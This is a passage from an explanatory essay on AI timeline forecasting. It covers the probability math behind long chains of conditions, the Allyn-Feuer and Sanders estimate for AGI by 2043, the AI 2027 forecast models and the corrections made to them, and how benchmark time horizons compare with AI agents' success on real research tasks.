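People also argue that AI will arrive soon because there are so many ways it could. Perhaps larger models will be enough, or better memory, or a new way of learning, or AI that improves its own algorithms. If any of these would do, the chance that at least one works is the chance that they don't all fail. For independent routes with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on:

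P(at least one works) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × …

If six independent routes each have a 20% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 74%. But if all six depend on computing power continuing to grow quickly, they may mostly succeed or fail together. With perfect correlation, the chance is only 20%. Correlation therefore makes it less likely that at least one of several alternatives works, even though it makes it more likely that every requirement on a long list is met.

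Avoiding extreme probabilities causes trouble here too. Costello and Watts suppose that people estimate a probability by recalling examples and misread each one with some small probability d. The average estimate of a true probability P is then:

(1 − 2d) × P + d

This pulls every estimate toward 50%. Take d = 10% as an illustration. Someone will then estimate a true probability of 95% at 86%, and a true probability of 2% at 11.6%. These errors look harmless until the forecaster combines ten of them:

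| Question | True answer | Answer from the noisy estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Will all ten steps succeed, if each has a 95% chance given the earlier ones? | 60% | 22% |
| Will at least one of ten independent routes work, if each has a 2% chance? | 18% | 71% |

The same forecaster could conclude that a short timeline is unlikely or likely, depending on whether they list the abilities it requires or the routes by which it could happen. If they try both and get very different answers, their estimates are probably inconsistent.

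### Ten steps to 0.4%

The best-known estimate of this kind for AI is in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023), written for a contest run by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Ted Sanders worked at OpenAI and had done well in several forecasting competitions, and Ari Allyn-Feuer worked on AI at the drug company GSK. By "transformative AGI" they meant AI that can do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at or below human cost, which they set at $25 an hour.

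They listed ten events and gave each one a probability of happening by 2043, given that the earlier ones do:

| Event | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Developers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| They find a way for AGI to learn faster than people | 40% | 24% |
| Running an AGI costs less than $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies invent cheap, good robots and build them in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
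| Production of chips and electricity grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
| Delays caused by AI itself don't derail it | 90% | 0.67% |
| Wars don't derail it | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% | 0.42% |
| Severe depressions don't derail it | 95% | 0.40% |

None of these probabilities is extreme, but their product is one in 250. The first three account for most of the reduction. Even if the other seven events were certain, the product would be only 3.8%.

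The definition also matters. Most people with aggressive timelines are forecasting AI that can do a programmer's or a researcher's job, which doesn't require robots and may not require enough chips to replace the whole workforce. Removing those two rows raises the estimate to 1.4%. That is still low, but a forecaster would also have to revise the remaining figures, because they too assume that AI has to do everyone's job. An estimate of 0.4% for AI that can cheaply do everyone's job by 2043, including physical work like plumbing, doesn't contradict a 50% chance of Automated Coder by 2030.

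#### How much the answer moves

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders invite readers to substitute their own numbers, and say it takes unreasonably high ones to get above 10%. Here are some substitutions:

| Change | Product |
|---|---|
| None | 0.4% |
| Raise the chance of reaching $25 an hour from 16% to 60% | 1.5% |
| Raise every probability by ten points, to a maximum of 100% | 2.3% |
| Halve the chance of failure at every step | 12% |

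The last change puts the ten probabilities between 58% and 97.5%. A reader may well find some of those too high, but they aren't absurd, and together they make the answer thirty times as large. So the list can't establish that the true figure is below 1%. It mostly shows how confident someone has to be about each step to believe the figure is much higher.

#### Are the steps really separate?

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and discuss Silver's six stages. They say they avoided unconditional probabilities. For example, their 46% for chips and electricity assumes a world on track to build AGI, where investors would want more factories. Without that assumption, it would have been much lower. They raised their estimates of the risks of war and regulation for the same reason. They also say they kept the steps general enough to cover many routes, without assuming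 any particular algorithm.

Critics answered that several of the steps are not separate events. A better algorithm can make up for expensive chips, and a very capable AI can make do with worse robots. Suppose there are five sources of efficiency, each equally likely to come in above or below its target, and a surplus in one can make up for a shortfall in another. The chance that the total reaches its target is 50%. The chance that all five reach their own targets is 1 in 32, or about 3%. Multiplying the five probabilities gives the 3% figure, even though only the total has to reach its target.

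Sanders replied that they hadn't done this. Their estimate of running costs covers a wide range of possible computing needs, including those of algorithms much more efficient than the brain, and the later steps assume that this step has succeeded. The reply is fair for the third row but less convincing for the steps that depend on how much time is left.

The 70% for war, for instance, is the chance that no war delays AGI past 2043, not the chance that no war happens. A war that delayed developers by five years would matter if they would otherwise finish in 2041, but not if they would otherwise finish in 2030. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think that AGI by 2043 would probably come near the end of the period, which leaves little room for delay. A reader who is more optimistic about the algorithms should therefore also be more optimistic about wars, pandemics, regulation and depressions. Changing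 only one row, such as the one for running costs, would change the final estimate too little.

For this reason it would be better to treat a war as a delay in years than as a condition that AI either meets or fails. A forecaster could estimate a distribution for the date without disruptions, add a distribution of delays, and calculate the chance of finishing by 2043. A delay would then reduce that chance less if the date without disruptions were well before 2043.

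The list is also one-sided, with five rows for things that could slow AI down and none for surprises that could speed it up. A war over Taiwan might destroy chip factories, but it might also make governments spend far more on AI. One critic saw perhaps a 20% chance that an invasion of Taiwan would make AGI by 2043 more likely. Some objections barely change the result. Critics said, plausibly, that a severe depression is less likely in a world where AI already does much of the work, but removing that row only raises the answer from 0.40% to 0.42%.

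The biggest disagreement was about whether AI will speed up AI research. Sanders argued that automating half the work of a company with 400 employees would be like having 800 employees, which helps but isn't revolutionary when the company is short of chips for experiments. If this is wrong, nearly every row of the table is too low for the same reason, and shared errors like this make simple multiplication unreliable.

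Sanders also defended the low number by saying it came from uncertainty. He and Allyn-Feuer weren't sure about any of the ten steps, and thought people who gave AGI by 2043 a high probability were the overconfident ones, because they had to be nearly sure of all ten. Their argument holds if the steps are distinct and necessary. If the steps largely depend on one question, such as how fast AI research will go, a person only has to be confident about that question.

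#### What has happened since

Several of the rows depend on things that people can now check, at least partly.

The algorithms look more promising than they did in 2023. AI can now do some week-long software tasks and, as Patel pointed out, has solved a Millennium Prize problem, so 60% for the first row looks too low. People who think AI still needs a breakthrough in learning on the job would raise that estimate less.

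For the second row, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders used self-driving cars as an example of how slowly AI learns when it needs feedback from the physical world. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities, but they needed far more driving practice than a teenager does. This supports the claim that learning is slow, but not the claim that it will be a barrier for twenty years. Reinforcement learning has worked best on programming and mathematics, where feedback is easy to get, so progress there is weak evidence of how fast an AI could learn to teach swimming.

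The third row has the most influence because it has the lowest probability. The two thought that software and hardware would together have to become at least 100,000 times more efficient. If algorithms keep improving about threefold a year, as the falling price of running open models suggests, they alone would provide that gain in ten and a half years, or by around the end of 2033 counting from mid-2023. That is a long extrapolation, and the trend measures the cost of abilities that AI already has. But even at half that rate on a logarithmic scale, algorithms alone would take 21 years, just beyond the deadline, without counting any improvement in hardware. A 16% chance therefore looks hard to defend unless the first AGI needs vastly more computation than current models.

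Robots have had fewer clear tests. Erdil's prediction that AI will be able to fold laundry at roughly human speed in 2027 will provide one, although folding laundry is a long way from doing most manual jobs. Nothing has derailed progress so far, which is weak evidence about the last five rows. Together, those rows give a 38% chance of getting through twenty years without a derailment. If the risk is spread evenly, getting through the first three and a half years raises that chance to about 45%.

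If a reader changes the first three rows to 85%, 60% and 50%, the product becomes 2.7%. If an earlier expected date also raises the chance of avoiding a derailment from 38% to 70%, the product becomes 4.9%. That is twelve times the published figure, with no change to the rows for robots and chips. The probability still isn't high, but someone could reasonably believe that AI has a 4.9% chance of being able to replace nearly all human workers cheaply within seventeen years.

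### An unlikely story can contain a likely date

A scenario such as *AI 2027* includes details that, unlike the items on a list of requirements, aren't necessary for the outcome. An AI needs some way of learning new tasks to do a researcher's job, but it could do the job whether or not spies target its developers or the government reacts in a particular month.

Suppose someone gives a 30% chance to superhuman AI by a certain date, and writes a story in which it arrives by then. The story has five further details, each with a 50% chance given everything before it. The probability of the whole story is:

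30% × 0.5⁵ = 0.9%

The chance of superhuman AI by that date is still 30%. The other 29.1 percentage points cover stories in which it arrives by then but at least one of the details is different.

A scenario's details matter to its predicted date only if the date depends on them. If a scenario has a company build an enormous data center in 2026 and train its breakthrough model there, then a delay to the data center is a good reason to expect the model later, unless the company could train it elsewhere. If the scenario also has two governments sign a treaty after the model appears, the treaty prediction could be wrong without changing when the model arrives. Critics of short timelines often focus on the details that sound strangest, when they should focus on the ones that affect the date.

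Scenario writers have the opposite problem, since their readers may become too confident. Tversky and Kahneman point out that a plan's success is easy to describe when each step is likely, but the plan can fail in many ways that each seem unlikely. A scenario describes one smooth path to superhuman AI. A chip shortage, a failed training run, a lawsuit or something nobody has thought of might delay progress, but no single story of delay will be as convincing as the story of success.

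They still think scenarios are useful for stretching the imagination and showing that something could happen. To estimate how likely it is, a forecaster could borrow the design of the Istanbul experiment by asking some people for the probability of the event alone and asking others after they have read the story. If the story's readers give much higher numbers, they may have learned a good argument from it, but they should be able to state an argument other than the story's level of detail.

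### When multiplying is sound

The chain rule works well for a forecast from a list of required abilities if the forecaster follows a few rules:

- **Include only steps that the goal really needs.** For each one, ask what developers would do if it failed. If they could reach the goal some other way, add the probability of that route.
- **Explain the earlier successes before estimating the next one.** It isn't enough to write "given that the first four steps succeed". The forecaster should say why they would have succeeded, because the reason often makes the fifth more likely as well.
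- **Don't split up things that can compensate for each other.** If cheaper chips can make up for worse algorithms, estimate the total cost of running the AI, and treat possible disruptions as delays.
- **Put the common causes first.** Estimate how likely fast and slow AI research are, work out the chance of the whole list in each case, and then take the weighted average. This is easier than guessing ten conditional probabilities, and it makes the main disagreement visible.
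- **Merge some steps and estimate again.** A person who gives two steps 50% each, the second conditional on the first, should give the pair 25%. If 40% seems right for the pair, at least one of the three numbers has to change.
- **Try the same list on another question.** With a deadline of 2100, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders get 41%, about a hundred times their figure for 2043. A reader who finds one of those believable and the other absurd has a reason to go back to the individual steps.

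## What happened when AI 2027 used both methods on one question?

*AI 2027* used both trend extrapolation and a list of required abilities to forecast when AI would reach the same milestone, Superhuman Coder. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) defines this as an AI that can do any coding task in AI research. An AI company could use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many copies as it has research engineers, and each copy would finish tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. People could still choose the experiments.

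### Extending the time horizon

The simpler method starts from the 80% time horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was 15 minutes in early 2025. Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, then a part-time intern at METR, extended it with these middle estimates:

| Input | Lifland | Jurkovic |
|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon that Superhuman Coder requires | 10 work-years | 1.5 work-months |
| First doubling time | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
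| Chance that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | 45% | 40% |
| Chance that the doubling time stays constant | 45% | 50% |
| Chance that each doubling takes 10% more time | 10% | 10% |
| Extra time to become fast and cheap enough | 4 months | 4 months |
| Lead of companies' private models over public ones | 1.2 months | 1.2 months |
| Speed of algorithmic progress once Superhuman Coder exists | 8.5 times normal | 5.5 times normal |

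Most of these inputs are ranges, and a simulation draws from them thousands of times. Lifland's range for the required horizon runs from one month to 1,200 years. He thought an AI that could do six months of real work would be enough, but raised the figure to ten years because METR's tasks are tidier than real work.

Going from 15 minutes to ten work-years takes 16.3 doublings. These take 73 months in total if each doubling takes 4.5 months, or 37 months if the first takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. After the adjustments for cost, speed and private models, Lifland's middle estimates give July 2031 in the first case and July 2028 in the second.

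But the published model gave much earlier dates. The AI Futures Project later reported that, with the same estimates, the model gave September 2028 for constant doublings and January 2027 for shrinking ones. The difference comes from the last row of the table. The forecasters assumed that AI would increasingly speed up AI research on the way to Superhuman Coder, which cut the remaining time almost in half.

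### Benchmarks and gaps

Lifland put more weight on the other method, which begins with RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research engineering tasks. One task is to make a piece of code run faster. People given eight hours had a median score of 0.66, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 0.6 when it could make many attempts and keep the best. The forecasters counted the benchmark as saturated at 1.5, roughly what they thought the best human could score in eight hours.

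They fitted an S-shaped curve to past scores, and it reached 1.5 during 2026. An AI with that score would still be far from Superhuman Coder, so they listed the remaining gaps and estimated how many months each would take at the 2024 pace of AI progress. Forecasters from the company FutureSearch did the same:

| Gap | What the AI must be able to do | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
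| Time horizon | Month-long projects with clear instructions and tests | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Engineering complexity | Projects in codebases of up to 500,000 lines or more | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Feedback loops | Projects with a vague description and no tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Parallel projects | Several projects whose code interacts | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Specialization | The exact projects that AI companies work on | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
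| Cost and speed | The same work with 30 times the copies at 30 times the speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Other | Anything the list has missed | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| **Sum of the medians** | | **42.5** | **32.6** | **74.6** |

Each milestone includes all the earlier ones, so the months add up instead of overlapping. The simulation also sets the correlation between the gaps at 0.7, which makes both very early and very late dates more likely. It then shortens the total to allow for AI speeding up research. Without that step, Lifland's median would have been about four years later.

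Including an "other" row is sensible because a list may be incomplete. But nobody can measure a gap that hasn't been identified, and this row accounts for nine months of the 32-month difference between Lifland's total and FutureSearch's.

### Why did FutureSearch get 2032?

The two methods gave these median dates:

| | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the time horizon | August 2027 | 2027 | No forecast |
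| Benchmarks and gaps | December 2028 | 2027 | January 2032 |
| Allowing for factors outside the models | 2030 | 2028 | November 2033 |

Lifland's dates from the two methods were 16 months apart, but different forecasters using the gap method got dates three years or more apart. FutureSearch used the same range as Lifland for RE-Bench saturation and expected the time-horizon gap to close sooner than he did. They roughly agreed about the measured trends, so their disagreement was mainly about what those trends didn't cover.

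According to Dan Schwarz of FutureSearch, the biggest disagreement was about feedback. FutureSearch doubted that success on tasks with checkable answers would carry over to vague assignments. If a project takes a person six months, researchers may also need about six months to produce a good example of it or to check an AI's attempt.

Lifland based his estimate of six months for this gap on several guesses. He guessed that working without the chance to pick the best of many attempts would take 1 to 18 months of progress, that this was only 5% to 50% of the problem, and that earlier milestones would already have solved most of the rest. He asked OpenAI's o3-mini to combine the guesses, got a range of 0.8 to 45 months, and thought it seemed about right. His median of 6 months is the geometric mean of the two ends of that range, which is too wide to rule out FutureSearch's estimate of 18 months.

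They also disagreed about large codebases. Lifland treated the size of a codebase like a time horizon, with a doubling time of its own. FutureSearch thought a 20,000-line change to a huge codebase was a different kind of problem, which might need new training data that is hard to make.

FutureSearch's estimate for the cost and speed row has since done better than Lifland's. In December 2025 Lifland noted a mistake in his reasoning about that row and said the correct calculation would have given 0.7 years from one set of data and 1.9 years from another. That range, about 9 to 22 months, includes FutureSearch's estimate of 13.5 months and is above his original 6.9.

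### titotal's critique

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* after going through the code. Lifland and Kokotajlo replied briefly at the time and at length later that year. They paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes but rejected the conclusion that the model was bad.

titotal objected to giving a 40% or 45% probability to one curve, in which each doubling takes exactly 10% less time than the last. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the horizon on that curve becomes infinite after 45 months, around the end of 2028. Shortly before then, it would go from 1,000 work-years to 10,000 in about five weeks. titotal asked what could improve an AI that much in five weeks, since the model counts research done by AI separately.

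One of the published arguments for the curve was that companies now release their models sooner after training them. titotal pointed out that this would make recent progress look faster than it was, and the forecasters withdrew the argument. But they defended the curve's general shape and said they should have given it more than 45% probability. Their main reason was that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, and a horizon with a constant doubling time never becomes infinite.

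That is a fair reason to expect faster-than-exponential growth at some point, but it doesn't show that such growth starts at 15 minutes or that the right figure is 10%. The model's dates depend on both. Lifland later estimated how hard each doubling would be, without looking at what his estimates implied for the curve, and found that the curve was too aggressive at short horizons. titotal was right about this curve, but didn't show that a constant doubling time is more likely.

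**The starting horizon hardly matters.** The date when this curve becomes infinite depends only on the first doubling time. A Reddit user changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the most likely date for Superhuman Coder was still mid-2026.

The forecasters replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time, because in their view greater capability is what makes doublings easier. For example, an AI with a horizon of about one minute is four doublings behind one with a horizon of 15 minutes. Its first doubling would take 4.5 / 0.9⁴, or 6.9 months, and it would reach an infinite horizon almost two years after the 15-minute AI.

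This answers the objection to the curve itself. But the experiment shows that when the curve is this steep, the date depends little on METR's measurement of the current horizon and a lot on the forecasters' estimates of the doubling time and the 10%.

The model fit the past poorly. When titotal ran it backwards, it implied that AI progress was about 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022 because of help from AI. Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI had made algorithmic progress 3% to 30% faster.

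A bug caused this. Suppose AI makes research 1.1 times as fast now and 8.5 times as fast at Superhuman Coder. The forecasters meant to interpolate the extra speed, which goes from 0.1 to 7.5, but the code interpolated the whole multiplier. Halfway there, the two calculations give very different answers:

- Intended: 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) = 1.87
- Actual: √(1.1 × 8.5) = 3.06

Fixing the bug moved the median about nine months later. It also made the accelerating curve fit past horizons much better, though the forecasters admitted this was partly luck, since they hadn't compared the model with past data before publishing it. The fix made the constant-doubling version fit the earliest models worse.

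Even a good fit wouldn't have settled much. titotal fitted two accelerating curves to METR's 11 data points, and they matched about equally well. By 2030, the time horizon was infinite on one curve and only a few months on the other. The forecasters agreed with this point and said they would happily have published it themselves.

The *AI 2027* website showed a smooth curve running through past AI models to a Superhuman Coder in early 2027. The curve was an illustration made separately from the forecasting model. According to its caption, each doubling got 15% easier, but the forecasting model used 10%. Lifland had meant to replace the curve with a real run of the model but ran out of time. Kokotajlo and Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, later posted versions of the graph with new AI models added and said that the results fitted their prediction.

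The forecasters apologized and corrected the website. While preparing their reply, they also found that another bug had kept the curve from matching its caption. They said in their defense that the curve was higher in 2025 than typical runs of the model, so comparing new results with the real model would have made the model look better. That may be true, but titotal's criticism was right, because comparing new data with a different curve doesn't test the model.

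titotal also found that the simulation never used the curve fitted to RE-Bench scores. It used a range of saturation dates that each forecaster had typed in. The curve reached 1.5, the score that counted as saturation, only because the forecasters had assumed a ceiling of around 2. With a ceiling of 1.4, it would never have reached saturation. titotal at first accused the forecasters of leaving the typed-in dates out of the write-up, then found the dates there and apologized. The forecasters conceded that the RE-Bench step had little point and blamed this largely on a lack of time.

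After the AI 2027 team corrected all the errors that titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, had found, Lifland's median from the time-horizon method moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a Superhuman Coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. This is a big change for a forecast whose main selling point was the year 2027, but 30% is still a high probability for something so important.

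### One model instead of two

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced both methods with the AI Futures Model. The new model no longer uses RE-Bench or the separate list of gaps, though a user can still add one overall gap. The first milestone it forecasts is Automated Coder.

The main change is that the time horizon now grows with effective compute rather than directly with calendar time, and the forecaster uses it to estimate how much effective compute Automated Coder requires. In an example with invented numbers, the best AI used 10²⁷ operations of effective compute, and its horizon has to double ten more times. The next doubling takes a 0.3 increase in the exponent (about twice as much effective compute). If every doubling takes the same increase, Automated Coder requires 10³⁰ operations. If each increase is 8% smaller than the one before, which is the group's median estimate,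 it requires about 10²⁹·¹.

The model then projects effective compute from the supply of chips, the number of human researchers, and the help they get from AI. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, the example gives a date 2.1 or 3 years away. If growth in the chip supply slows and effective compute takes two years to grow tenfold, the wait doubles. Extending METR's graph by date would miss this delay.

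With Lifland's median estimates and an accelerating horizon, the new model put Superhuman Coder in December 2031, five years later than the old one. The AI Futures Project attributes the change to four things:

- about two years from expecting less help from AI before Superhuman Coder, partly because improvements to algorithms get harder to find
- about one year from slower projected growth in computing power and staff
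- about one year from counting the computing power that experiments need
- about one year from new estimates of other inputs, including how fast the time horizon grows

Most of this came from fixing the model rather than new evidence about AI. Someone who trusted the first version would have been wrong by years because of omissions its makers could have noticed in April.

The new model's forecast still depended heavily on its assumption about whether doublings get easier. Kokotajlo found that assuming constant doublings delayed his date for Automated Coder by five years, to 2034. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by Thomas Kwa, reports that changing the input for how quickly doublings get easier could move the date from 2028 to 2049. Kwa doubts that anyone can estimate this input well, because time horizon is too poorly defined.

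### Coding uplift and revenue

In August 2026 the group added two other ways, which it calls anchors, to set the required level of effective compute. One uses the revenue of the leading AI company. So far, revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and a forecaster can extend that relationship to the revenue they would expect at Automated Coder. The problem is that revenue also depends on prices, competition and the share of chips that serve customers.

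The other new anchor is coding uplift, the factor by which AI multiplies the productivity of an AI company's programmers. All three forecasters give this anchor the most weight. Its threshold is easier to think about than a time horizon, because a company that would rather lose its programmers than its AI must already be getting enormous help from the AI.

Lifland and colleagues also describe a simple version that needs only three numbers. An uplift of 1 means that AI doesn't help at all, so they subtract 1 and assume that the rest grows exponentially:

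months to Automated Coder = doubling time × log₂((required uplift − 1) / (present uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates are a present uplift of 2, a required uplift of 20 and a doubling time of 5 months. The extra output therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from August 2026 puts Automated Coder in May 2028.

Changing one number at a time gives these dates:

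| Change | Automated Coder |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Required uplift is 32 | September 2028 |
| Present uplift is 4 | September 2027 |
| Present uplift is 1.04 | April 2030 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Doubling time is 10 months | March 2030 |

The threshold matters much less than it did for time horizons. Raising it from 20 to 32, the figure the full model implies, delays the forecast by less than four months. But forecasters know surprisingly little about how much AI helps programmers, whereas they can measure time horizons fairly well. The 1.04 is Kokotajlo's approximate lower bound. It comes from a METR study that found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which was probably an underestimate because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. The 4 is the average answer in a survey of Anthropic's staff in April 2026.

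The doubling time is even less certain. An earlier Anthropic survey had given a multiplier of 1.25, so the extra output grew from 0.25 to 3 in seven months, doubling every two months. The group lengthened this to 3.5 months because the newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, was ahead of Anthropic's usual trend. Kokotajlo then chose 5 months, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower.

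Kokotajlo argues that employees may well exaggerate, but that this affects the growth rate only if they exaggerate more than they used to. That is reasonable if the surveys are comparable, but these covered different groups of people. The earlier figure was a median among 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool, and the later one was a geometric mean from a different survey, so together they are weak evidence of a trend.

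### Do the anchors confirm each other?

All three anchors gave similar dates for Automated Coder. Kokotajlo had guessed the inputs without working out the results, so he was struck by the agreement and became slightly more confident.

It should make other people only slightly more confident too. The same person chose the inputs for all three anchors, and someone who already expects Automated Coder around 2028 may find inputs that produce that date more plausible. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that they could have done this subconsciously, and that Lifland had seen the simple model's results before he chose his inputs for uplift.

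The anchors also share most of the model. Each anchor sets only the required level of effective compute, and the same projection of chips, researchers and help from AI turns that level into a date. If that projection is too fast, all three dates will be too early but will still agree.

Suppose each of the three anchors' dates is typically wrong by two years. Averaging them would reduce the typical error to about 1.2 years if their errors were independent, but only to about 1.8 years if the errors had a correlation of 0.7.

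Still, the agreement has some value. When the group relied on time horizon alone, it could easily have picked a level that made no sense in terms of revenue or uplift. Adding those two anchors makes a large mistake of that kind less likely.

A forecast by someone else, such as Kwa's, is a better check. Kwa's model has eight inputs, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model, and doesn't use time horizons. It assumes the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, f, follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. People do the remaining tasks, so research labor becomes 1/(1 − f) times as productive. Kwa put f between 25% and 50% in January 2026, which would make research labor 1.33 to 2 times as productive. If f were 99%, it would be 100 times as productive.

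METR's model puts the median date for 99% automation in 2032, even though it leaves out accelerating time horizons and never reaches full automation. 99% automation is a more demanding milestone than Automated Coder, so the later date doesn't contradict Kokotajlo's. But Kwa built and wrote up the model in about 15 hours, borrowed its parts from earlier models, and based its inputs on educated guesses, some from other timeline models. Kwa also thinks the model probably can't be tested against the past, because AI did so little AI research before 2025.

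## Do benchmark trends carry over to real research work?

A trend can predict when AI will reach a goal only if the measured quantity rises in step with progress toward that goal. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project called METR's tasks "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". Even the best available benchmark can be a poor guide to when AI will do a researcher's job. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Google published figures on how well AI handles their own staff's work, so forecasters can now compare benchmark trends with results on real work.

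### Why benchmark tasks suit AI

A typical benchmark task is to make a piece of code run twice as fast without breaking any tests. The AI has everything it needs in one folder, and a program scores the result. A researcher is more likely to have to find out why a new model has become worse at long documents. No program can score all the steps this takes: deciding what "worse" means, guessing at some causes, choosing an experiment that could tell them apart, and noticing if the experiment was flawed.

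Training makes the difference larger. Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt. If a test takes one minute, a single machine can score 1,440 attempts a day. If it takes three months to find out whether a research direction was good, a team gets four scores a year. Newsroom America gives choosing a research direction as an example of a task that is hard to train this way. Companies therefore train their models most on tasks like those in benchmarks, so benchmark scores can rise faster than usefulness in other work.

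Real work isn't always harder for AI than benchmark tasks, though. Cotra notes that by February 2026 agents had written a web browser and a C compiler and ported a giant game, though not perfectly. These projects would take a person weeks or months, so the agents did better than their measured time horizons suggested. But these projects are unusually well specified. A C compiler, for example, has a published standard and plenty of existing programs to test it on. So agents' success probably depends mostly on whether a task has a clear, checkable answer, as most benchmark tasks do.

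### How often do OpenAI's agents finish real tasks?

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 18, 2026) estimates how often coding agents finish the tasks that OpenAI's researchers give them. OpenAI's earlier *Research acceleration* report (September 2026) explains the basic method. An AI classifier judged whether the agent had succeeded, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long they would probably take a person. OpenAI excluded tasks with an uncertain outcome and any data point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. "Researcher" meant anyone in the research organization, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

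EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that OpenAI updated this method for the November comparison, which counts only successes without human intervention:

| Estimated human time | Success in March | Success in October | What METR's curve implies for a 40-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | 91% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | 84% |

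The last column is for a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours, roughly the one-work-week horizon reported for GPT-6 Astra, and an 80% horizon a fifth as long, or 8 hours. On METR's tasks, such a model should fail about one in ten of the shorter ones, but OpenAI's agents failed more than half.

The 35% figure counts only tasks that agents completed unaided. In the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one intervention. If that was still true in October, agents succeeded on more than 70% of those tasks when people could help. In the same report, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern" that could do tasks lasting a few days. OpenAI defined the intern as working under human direction on well-defined tasks, so this claim and the 35% unaided success rate on shorter tasks can both be true.

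Success also varied by kind of work. Between August 1 and October 18, agents succeeded without help 79% of the time when monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time when writing code for inference and serving (running finished models for users). Programming is one of the areas where benchmark scores have risen fastest, but the 25% rate suggests that a single success rate may not describe all programming work.

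OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they delegate. This could explain much of the improvement. Suppose half of the two-to-four-hour tasks in March were tidy, and agents succeeded on 40% of them, while the other half were vague, and agents succeeded on 6%. The overall success rate would be 23%. If researchers then stopped delegating the vague tasks, the rate would rise to 40% even if the agents hadn't improved.

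The bias could also go the other way. As agents improve, people trust them with harder work, which lowers the success rate. According to the September report, researchers delegated more high-level and long tasks over the year, so this probably happened to some extent. Nobody can tell from the published rates which effect was larger.

### Naam's comparison

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used these data to criticize extrapolations of METR's trend. Ramez Naam is a futurist and novelist who predicted the solar boom long before most people, according to the introduction to his *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). He does not object to exponential curves in general.

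Naam compared two time horizons for the same models, each the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. The benchmark horizon is an estimate for METR's tasks, based on the model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The in-house horizon is for real tasks done by a company's agents. The benchmark horizon was 33 times the in-house one at OpenAI and 41 times at Google. Google's figures come from *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), its October safety and security report on a Gemini 4 model. Naam also compared the in-house horizons with the curve in *AI 2027*, which was 111 times as high for OpenAI and 114 times as high for Google.

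His article also estimates that the best benchmark horizon on September 1 was 26.7 hours, or 133 times OpenAI's in-house horizon and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply in-house horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. These are roughly consistent with OpenAI's success rates, though they seem surprisingly short for agents that finish almost half of their two-to-four-hour tasks. Fitting METR's formula to the two October rates gives a 50% horizon of 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. The 80% horizon is so much shorter because in-house success falls slowly as tasks get longer.

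That makes the ratio of 33 less precise than it looks. If OpenAI's tasks hardly get harder between 2 and 30 minutes, as Nguyen and Fithian found for METR's tasks, a small change in the success rate could move the in-house horizon anywhere in that range. The ratio could then be anything from about 13 to 200, which is large even at the low end.

#### Impossible tasks

Critics of Naam's comparison pointed out that some real tasks are impossible. A researcher might ask an agent to find a bug that doesn't exist, or to implement an idea that could never work. METR can remove broken tasks from its benchmark, but nobody filters impossible requests out of a researcher's daily work.

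If a share u of the tasks is impossible, and the agent succeeds on the rest with probability p, then:

measured success = (1 − u) × p

If 15% of tasks are impossible, an agent needs a 94% success rate on the others to reach 80% overall. On METR's usual curve, if the 80% horizon is one fifth of the 50% horizon, the 94% horizon is one twenty-fifth of the 50% horizon. So the impossible tasks alone would make the in-house 80% horizon five times too short. If 20% of tasks were impossible, an agent would have to complete all the others to reach 80%, and if more than 20% were impossible, no agent could reach 80% at any task length.

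This is a good objection to using the 80% level, but it would only reduce the gap from a factor of 33 to about 7. The 50% horizon is much less sensitive to impossible tasks. It is 40 hours on METR's tasks and 2.2 hours at OpenAI, a factor of 18, which falls to 12 after allowing for 15% impossible tasks.

#### The choice of index

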